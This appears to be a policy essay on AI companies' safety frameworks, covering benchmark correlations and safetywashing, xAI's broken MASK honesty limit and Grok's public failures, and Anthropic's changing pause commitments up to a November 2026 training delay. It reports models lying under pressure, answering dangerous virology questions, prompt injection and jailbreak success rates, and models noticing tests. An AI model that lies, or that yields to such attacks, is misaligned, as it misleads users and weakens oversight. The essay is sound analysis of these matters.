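Safety frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, while most of the benchmarks test everyday behaviour, such as whether a model writes a scam email or gives a biased answer. This is a good reason not to expect a close relationship between the quality of a company's framework and its models' benchmark scores. A company could follow an excellent framework fully and still have a model that does badly on discrimination.

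The virology test comes closest to what the frameworks cover. In Winter 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 31.5% of the dangerous questions, Grok-4 answered 55% and GPT-5 answered 92.5%. The other five models, including Google's, answered all of them. The correlation between framework scores and test performance is 0.63 for that edition and 0.84 for Summer 2026. This is some of the better evidence that companies with better frameworks have safer models, though many companies are tied at or near 100% and xAI does far better than expected from its framework.

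The virology results also show how a company can follow its framework and still do badly. Google had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below all its capability thresholds, so its framework gave it no reason to make the model refuse these questions. Anthropic had already put its stricter protections in place and was paying outsiders up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that got biological weapons information past them. A model's behaviour depends on whether the company decides that a threshold has been reached and then acts, which a framework score doesn't measure.

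### Safetywashing

The leaders may also have better results simply because their models are more capable. Capability directly raises scores on some safety benchmarks. For example, choosing the one true statement among several popular myths depends partly on knowledge.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single capability score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, so a company could report steady progress on safety on those benchmarks just by building more capable models. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and argued that safety researchers should use benchmarks that don't rise automatically with capability.

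The Center for AI Safety's set of tests takes that approach, and the Future of Life Institute adopted it for the Winter 2025 index partly to avoid mistaking capability for safety. But at least one of the six tests, Humanity's Last Exam, may still have the problem, because it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model always reports 90% confidence and gets 20% of the answers right, the gap is 70 points. If a later model reports the same confidence but gets 45% right, the gap falls to 45 points, even though the model still doesn't report lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

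This gap narrowed for all seven companies with results in both editions. Anthropic's overall average improved from 38.8 to 34.8, but only because its gap fell from 64.1 to 28.1. Its average on the other five tests got slightly worse, going from 33.7 to 36.1. The newer model, Opus 4.7, lied under pressure more often on MASK (17.1, up from 3.9) and answered more of the dangerous virology questions (42.3%, up from 31.5%).

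However, capability can't explain all the differences in safety scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models in the Winter 2025 index but came second to last on the Center for AI Safety's tests. Z.ai led AIR-Bench in 2026, ahead of companies with more capable models.

### Other reasons the leaders come out ahead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more money and bigger safety teams than most of their rivals, so they can afford people to write a detailed framework and others to train models to refuse dangerous requests. That would produce a correlation between better frameworks and safer models even if the frameworks had no effect on the models. Existing safety practices could also improve the framework, since a company that already tests its models carefully can write a good one by describing what it does.

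The models compared also differ in age, which adds to the uncertainty. In Winter 2025 the institute compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, with DeepSeek's R1, which first came out in January. The 2026 edition compared GPT-5.5, released that spring, with a Mistral model from the previous December. Some of the apparent difference between companies may be progress across the whole industry over a few months.

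To separate these explanations, researchers would need data on many more companies, or a case in which something outside a company's control made it adopt a framework. New laws that require frameworks might eventually provide such a case. For now, the scores are consistent with frameworks improving safety a little, a lot or not at all.

### Whether the scorecards agree

The scorecards that measure disclosure agree well with one another. Among the eight companies with both a framework score from SaferAI and a score in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the correlation between the two scores is 0.86. OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top two on both, and Nvidia and Cohere rank in the last two. This agreement provides limited reassurance because both studies used only what companies had published, which gives companies that write a lot about safety an advantage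 on both.

Companies can also publish more about how they plan to handle future dangers while disclosing less about the models they already have. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, grades developers on how much they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. The biggest gaps concern training data, computing power and the effects of models once people are using them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the same year the average score fell.

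The measures of model behaviour are much less correlated with one another. In Winter 2025 the correlation between the Center for AI Safety's ranking and AIR-Bench's was only 0.17. xAI was third-best on one and last on the other, and Alibaba Cloud was the reverse. By Summer 2026 the correlation had risen to 0.59. Different tests therefore gave quite different results for which company had the safest models, even when they were run only weeks or months apart on models from the same companies.

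Part of the reason is that safety covers several qualities. Stanford HAI describes recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness. Results also depend on test conditions. On AILuminate, another safety benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards.

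## xAI: a published framework and the record of Grok

Elon Musk has warned for years that AI could be more "dangerous than nukes". In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted that warning with the conduct of Musk's own AI company, xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people in an app and publicly on Musk's social network, X, so outsiders can see many of its failures. Most companies describe their safety thresholds in words, but xAI's safety framework had two numerical limits that anyone could compare with the company's published test results.

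### From draft to framework

xAI signed the Seoul pledge and produced only a draft by the deadline of February 2025. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the limits were still blank. The entry for the Virology Capabilities Test was "X% (e.g. 15%)". Beside it xAI listed the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, and that of the best AI models, 35.4%. A second draft ten days later had the same placeholder.

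By mid-May, xAI had missed its own deadline for a final version of its safety framework, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover any version of Grok that people could use.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this during their hour-long demonstration, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) points out. They also released the model without a system card.

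xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI disclosed that Grok 4's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". With its safeguards removed, the model scored 60% on the text questions in the virology test. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, and instructions telling the model to refuse serious crimes. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay from the AI Lab Watch project, notes that xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse in late August. If so, people used Grok 4 for weeks without them.

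### Two numerical limits

xAI (2025) dated its final Risk Management Framework 20 August as well. The framework dealt with two kinds of danger: people using Grok to do severe harm, and people losing control of an AI system. xAI set one condition for releasing a model under each heading:

- it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio;
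- it must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure.

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester first puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie. It might have to defend a company against an accusation that is true, for instance. The tester then asks in a neutral setting what the model believes, and compares the two answers. xAI calculated the result as follows:

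dishonesty rate = questions where the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it ÷ all questions

xAI reported a rate of 0.43 for Grok 4, or about 430 lies in 1,000 questions. The limit allowed up to 499, so Grok 4 passed and could have told nearly 70 more lies without failing.

The formula also counts questions on which the model had no consistent belief to contradict. If there were 200 of those, Grok 4 would have lied on 430 of the remaining 800 questions, or 54%, and still have met a limit of "less than 1 out of 2".

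MASK is designed to tempt models into lying, so these figures don't mean that Grok 4 lied in 43% of ordinary conversations. But xAI had already used the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before each conversation, to tell the model to be honest, and reported that this made it lie less. A much lower rate was possible, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.9% in the AI Safety Index.

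xAI did not explain why it chose one half. It published the limit and Grok 4's score with the same date, so it probably knew that its best model would pass. The AI Lab Watch essay has a more basic objection, which is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. That goes a little far, since a model that readily lies would be harder to supervise. Still, a model could pass MASK easily and be dangerous in other ways.

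### Over the limit within a week

The table shows the MASK results for Grok models released since the framework came out.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Within the limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
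| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (new scoring) | xAI had dropped the limit |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% (new scoring) | xAI had dropped the limit |

Six days after xAI published the limit, Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, broke it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4 but did not mention the limit. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant.

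The framework had no exception for coding models, as the AI Lab Watch essay pointed out. Drew reported the breach for The Information in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI could have cited another passage in the framework, which allows for cases where the benefits of a release outweigh the risk identified by a benchmark. It didn't make that argument in the card, and a limit would do little to constrain the company if it could exceed it whenever it saw enough benefit.

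Honesty matters in coding too, because a programmer needs to know whether the model ran the tests it claims to have run. xAI later built its own benchmark for this, and in 2026 it reported that Grok 4.5 made fewer false claims about its work than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison.

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit in one of its two settings. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives the 63% figure and recommends turning reasoning on to reduce the problem.

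Grok 4.1 passed at 49%, but chance alone can move a score on a 1,000-question test by about three points in either direction, so the model's true rate could have been 50% or higher. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training the model to be honest reduced its lying. That may be true, but the published rate was higher than Grok 4's.

The same card has the best available evidence on the biology and chemistry limit. xAI's filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology knowledge and almost none of those for chemistry, both within the 5% limit. When the requests included an attack meant to fool the filter, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. The model might still have refused some of the requests that got through. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to people trying to get around the safeguards, who are the most important to stop.

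xAI deserves some credit here. Outsiders caught the breach only because it had set a number and then published a result that broke it.

### The framework in 2026

Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that xAI would merge with his rocket company, SpaceX, in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By July the combined company had sold shares to the public and bought the coding start-up Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The AI business now trades as SpaceXAI, though its legal name is still xAI.

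xAI changed its framework twice around this time. It wrote the version dated 30 December (xAI, 2025) to comply with California's SB 53. That version kept the two numerical limits and added regular audits of whether staff were following the framework.

xAI (2026) then replaced it with a version that took effect on 30 June and has no numerical limits at all. The new framework borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It adds large-scale manipulation to the list of dangers and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also promises to release a model only if it judges the risks to be "acceptable", after taking all the evidence into account.

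This is stricter in one respect, because xAI now describes the assessment as a precondition for release. But xAI could release another model that lied on 71.9% of MASK questions and still comply by calling the risk acceptable.

xAI still publishes MASK results, but it has changed how it scores them. It no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this, since an actor reading a script isn't lying. By the new method Grok 4.5's rate was only 0.67%, which xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90% for the next model, after a correction. Neither card includes a score by the old method, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from Grok 4.20's 27% came from more honest models and how much from more lenient scoring.

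Grok 4.20 had already improved on Grok 4's 43%, though on a modified version of the test. It did worse on two other measures, for which xAI had set no limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material the model was working on succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%.

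### What went wrong in public

The failures that made Grok notorious had little to do with either limit. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had again changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

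That explanation is xAI's own, but even if it is complete, it shows a weakness in the framework. xAI listed system prompts among its safeguards, and its card for Grok 4 described prompt instructions as its main protection against dishonesty and similar behaviour. Yet the August framework, which came three months after the second incident, had no specific rule about who could change system prompts.

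Musk said Grok had made the antisemitic posts in July because it was "too eager to please" its users. The framework did not mention hate speech, but it described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because xAI could watch its public conversations and respond quickly to problems.

The sexualised images were a more serious failure, and xAI had plenty of warning. Dataconomy reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos when asked. Around the new year, X users used it this way on a huge scale, and some of the pictures were of children. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's risk as unacceptable that January. It found that Grok had enabled the widespread creation of non-consensual fake sexual images, including of minors, and produced harmful content even in its "Kids Mode".

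Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. An open investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In May, SpaceX warned investors about the legal and regulatory risks around Grok, as Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*.

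The August framework focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and did not mention sexual images of adults or children. xAI's model cards listed child sexual abuse material among the things Grok should refuse to help with, but they tested the model's written answers, and a separate tool called Grok Imagine makes the pictures. The Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the scandal, mentions that tool but reports no tests of the images it produces.

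Grok 4.5 and 4.6 complied with none of the requests in xAI's child safety tests. Both models produce only text, and at launch neither was available in Grok's consumer apps or on X, where the scandal happened.

xAI could fairly reply that its rivals' frameworks concentrate on catastrophes too, and nothing in the scandal shows that it broke its own.

### xAI's account and its falling grade

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says that it tests for safety throughout a model's development and is hiring safety researchers. Its model cards show some progress. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20 and published the Grok 4.5 card six days after release, compared with six weeks for Grok 4. In November 2025, it also admitted that it had run only the English questions of a refusal test that its first cards described as covering six languages. Grok 4 had appeared to answer almost none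 of the harmful requests, but Grok 4.1 answered 5–7% when xAI ran the test properly.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered xAI's overall score from 1.17 in Winter 2025 to 0.65 in Summer 2026, the second-largest drop of any company. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to the decision to release a model, which fairly describes what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers were criticising a version of the framework that still had numerical thresholds.

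The image scandal directly explains little of the drop. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in Winter 2025, with a score of 0.57. That domain is a sixth of the total, so a fall to zero would account for less than 0.1 points of the 0.52-point drop in the overall score. Most of the decline came from domains such as governance and information sharing.

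## Anthropic and the promise to pause

xAI set a numerical limit, broke it within a week and later dropped it. Anthropic's record is harder to judge. It has the top overall grade in the AI Safety Index, and it made the best-known pause commitment in the industry. In September 2023 it promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model, although its new policy did not clearly require it to.

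### How the original promise worked

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to act and copy itself without human help. Each level had its own list of protections. The rule had four steps:

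1. test models every three months, and whenever their "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold;
2. build a margin into the tests, so that they would give a warning well before a model became dangerous;
3. if a model failed the tests, put the next level's protections in place;
4. if those protections weren't ready, pause.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the last step as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

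Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024, with version 2.0. Instead of using a fixed set of tests, Anthropic now had to make a case that each model was still far enough below the capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold before the full safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it had no such measures, it would have to withdraw the model or, if the danger was theft, delete the model's weights.

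A footnote in version 2.0 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. The promise to pause was therefore already conditional on rivals' behavior more than a year before Anthropic withdrew it.

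| Version | What would trigger a pause | Who decided | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model reaches the next safety level before its protections are ready | Anthropic, using tests that its board had approved in advance | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model may have crossed a threshold, and neither the required safeguards nor adequate temporary ones are ready | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | No fixed tests; routine testing every six months |
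| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Same | New thresholds; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Weaker security requirement for ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic can't make a strong enough case for safety, and either it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals can | Same, but the board must also approve some decisions | No general promise to pause |

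Anthropic (2026) lists four small revisions since then. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still in force in early December.

### Rules that changed just before they applied

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted four lapses, which it still lists on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the policy may have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. The tests in one area weren't designed to provide the promised safety margin.

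Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. No outsider confirmed that, but Anthropic did publish a list of its own breaches, which few companies have done. It dealt with the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because it had found that rushed teams tested less well. It dropped the numerical safety margin because nobody knew how to measure one reliably. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic resolved both breaches by relaxing the rule.

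The next two changes came just before the stronger protections were first needed. Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, so that it would always know what to look for next. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government.

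Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the stronger protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that it could. The protections included filters for weapons requests and tighter controls on access to the model weights. Anthropic has used ASL-3 for several later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

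This is one of the few public cases in which an "if-then" commitment worked as intended. When the test results became ambiguous, Anthropic assumed the worst and gave users a more restricted product. It didn't need to pause because its safeguards were ready, although they met a standard that it had lowered the week before.

Anthropic's explanation, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that a biological weapons attack is more likely to start with a jailbreak that many people can use than with an employee stealing the weights. This is plausible, but the timing is a problem because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the threat or found that it couldn't meet the original standard in time.

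### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opened with the 2023 commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

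The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for AI that could do most of the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even the best-resourced governments couldn't steal it or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own, more modest plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish what it finds. Anthropic could carry out this plan and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

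The two columns are closer for less capable models. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and expected to meet its own recommendations for the industry on basic biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 therefore left existing safeguards in place but removed the guarantee that stronger ones would be ready before Anthropic built a more dangerous model.

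Anthropic replaced that guarantee with two kinds of document. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, must cover all its public models and some internal ones, estimate the remaining danger, and explain why the benefits justify it. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals, with target dates, for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as "hard commitments".

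Some of the oversight became stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve each Risk Report. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. If Anthropic removes important parts of a report on its most capable models before publishing it, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and may publicly disagree with it. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

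These changes make it easier to see how Anthropic reasons about risk, but harder to show that it has broken a rule. Under version 2.2, releasing a model above a threshold without the required safeguards would have breached the policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can release the same model and still comply if it publishes an explanation of why the benefits outweigh the risks, even if readers find the explanation unconvincing.

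### The pause that remains

Anthropic's appendix on competitors still contains a limited promise to delay. The promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year. Even for these models, whether Anthropic must delay depends on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
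|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close rival has weak protections | No promise to delay |

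If a competitor adopts only one better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The last row of the table is the most likely case, since several companies are close together at the frontier and their safety practices differ widely. The standard of proof also makes a delay less likely. Anthropic has to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and companies don't readily share their plans or security arrangements. It says it will use its best judgement when it lacks information, but it has no firm duty to wait if it knows little about its rivals.

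After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This was already true, since any company may stop work on its own product. The same revision clarified that a model counts as "highly capable" only if it doubles the rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. Doubling progress is probably the higher bar, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers don't automatically get.

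### The case for a conditional promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic argued that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

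In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, put rough numbers on the argument when defending Anthropic in November. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points if Anthropic stops and nobody else does. On those numbers, stopping is the worse choice even for someone who thinks a 20% risk of disaster is appalling.

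The conclusion depends on rivals behaving the same way with or without Anthropic. If Anthropic's models make other companies hurry, its rivals might be safer without it, and their 60% would be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related objection to Anthropic's "race to the top". To lead the industry on safety, Anthropic has to stay near the front on capability, so it encourages rivals to race on both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade, because even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

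Competition is the main reason a company would want to skip a safeguard, so a promise that lapses under competition will tend to lapse when it is needed. If every company makes a promise like this, each can cite the others as its reason to continue, and none has to stop.

Conditional promises can still make an agreement easier to reach. If several companies each promise to stop when the others do, none has to fear stopping alone. The second row of Anthropic's table is a promise of this kind. It can work only if companies can check one another's safeguards, and they currently have few ways to do that.

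Another reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic had found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, since nobody knows in advance which protections will be needed. That is a good argument for changing the lists, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the promise to wait until adequate protections were ready.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promise

Other companies had made allowances for competition before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The table compares frameworks published in the first half of 2025, and Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised theirs.

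| Company | When it would hold back a model | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No release of a model with "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards are needed during development too | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | No general release of a model that reaches a threshold until an internal body approves the safety case | Treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little unless others adopt them |
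| Meta (February 2025) | No release of a "high" risk model; stop development at "critical" risk | A model is a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. It must confirm that the rival's release happened, announce that it is relaxing its rules, judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom but could still allow a gradual one, because OpenAI could meet it with very weak safeguards if the rival had almost none.

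Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, was firmer about pausing. It provided for pausing development or deployment if a model approached a threshold too early, although the company could also respond with extra precautions. The 2025 version focused on general release, which leaves Google more room to keep developing a model and using it internally.

The word "uniquely" gives Meta's clause a similar effect, though the clause doesn't mention competitors directly. If another company's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing unique and that it need not stop developing it. Otherwise, Meta's commitment to stop development at critical risk is the plainest of the four.

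OpenAI's normal requirement applies until a rival does something specific. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only once Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are either far behind or well protected. Both companies are responding to the same fear, but only OpenAI has to justify an exception. Although Anthropic has the best-graded framework, its pause clause is now weaker in this respect than that of OpenAI, its closest competitor.

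### What Anthropic has done under version 3.0

Anthropic has so far produced the documents it promised. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the case for safety into numbered claims, such as the claim that expected harm from its models' known bad tendencies is low. It also discusses how the argument could fail, for example if Anthropic has underestimated how often models notice they are being tested.

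Anthropic has also met several Roadmap goals. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic was not sure it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the work bears directly on how well its filters resist attack. The result suggests that a company can make real progress toward a public goal that it has explicitly refused to call a commitment.

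### The November 2026 delay

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Critics doubted that Anthropic would act on this. On 19 November, the day the company listed its shares, more than a hundred people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

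On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several measures:

- *Training:* Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.
- *Release:* it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models.
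- *Internal use:* it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.
- *Staff:* it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others.
- *Waiting period:* as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making AI more capable.

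News reports sometimes merged the first two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to the public release. According to Amodei, they apply to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain, while the pause on releases has no end date.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it hadn't made satisfactory progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough may also have affected the price.

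### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts.

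The 14-day waiting period could matter more. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support for its estimates. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself.

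Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has therefore adopted a much weaker version of the rule it recommends for everyone, repeating the division between company plans and industry recommendations it introduced in February. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

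However, Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve its security and alignment before training a more capable model. If it succeeds, that model could be safer even if it arrives only slightly later, so days of delay are the wrong measure of its aim. No published measure can yet show whether it has succeeded.

It is also uncertain whether Anthropic gave anything up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR staff working inside Anthropic may be able to check this, but outsiders have not seen a training schedule from before the decision.

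### Slowing down without a rule

Amodei described these measures as voluntary. The policy would have clearly required a delay only if Anthropic had a highly capable model and either a safe lead or uniformly careful rivals. Amodei himself said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a safe lead hard to establish. The release pause is more closely connected to the policy, because Anthropic had promised to keep its misuse filters at least as strong as before. But Amodei's stated reason for the pause was that more capable models needed better filters, which goes further than that promise.

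The wording of Anthropic's policy was a poor guide to its conduct both before and after it dropped the promise to pause. While the promise was in force, Anthropic never publicly had to pause, and it lowered the ASL-3 security standard just before that standard first applied. The release pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, yet it was very close to what the 2023 policy would have required, which was to hold back a more capable model until its safeguards were adequate.

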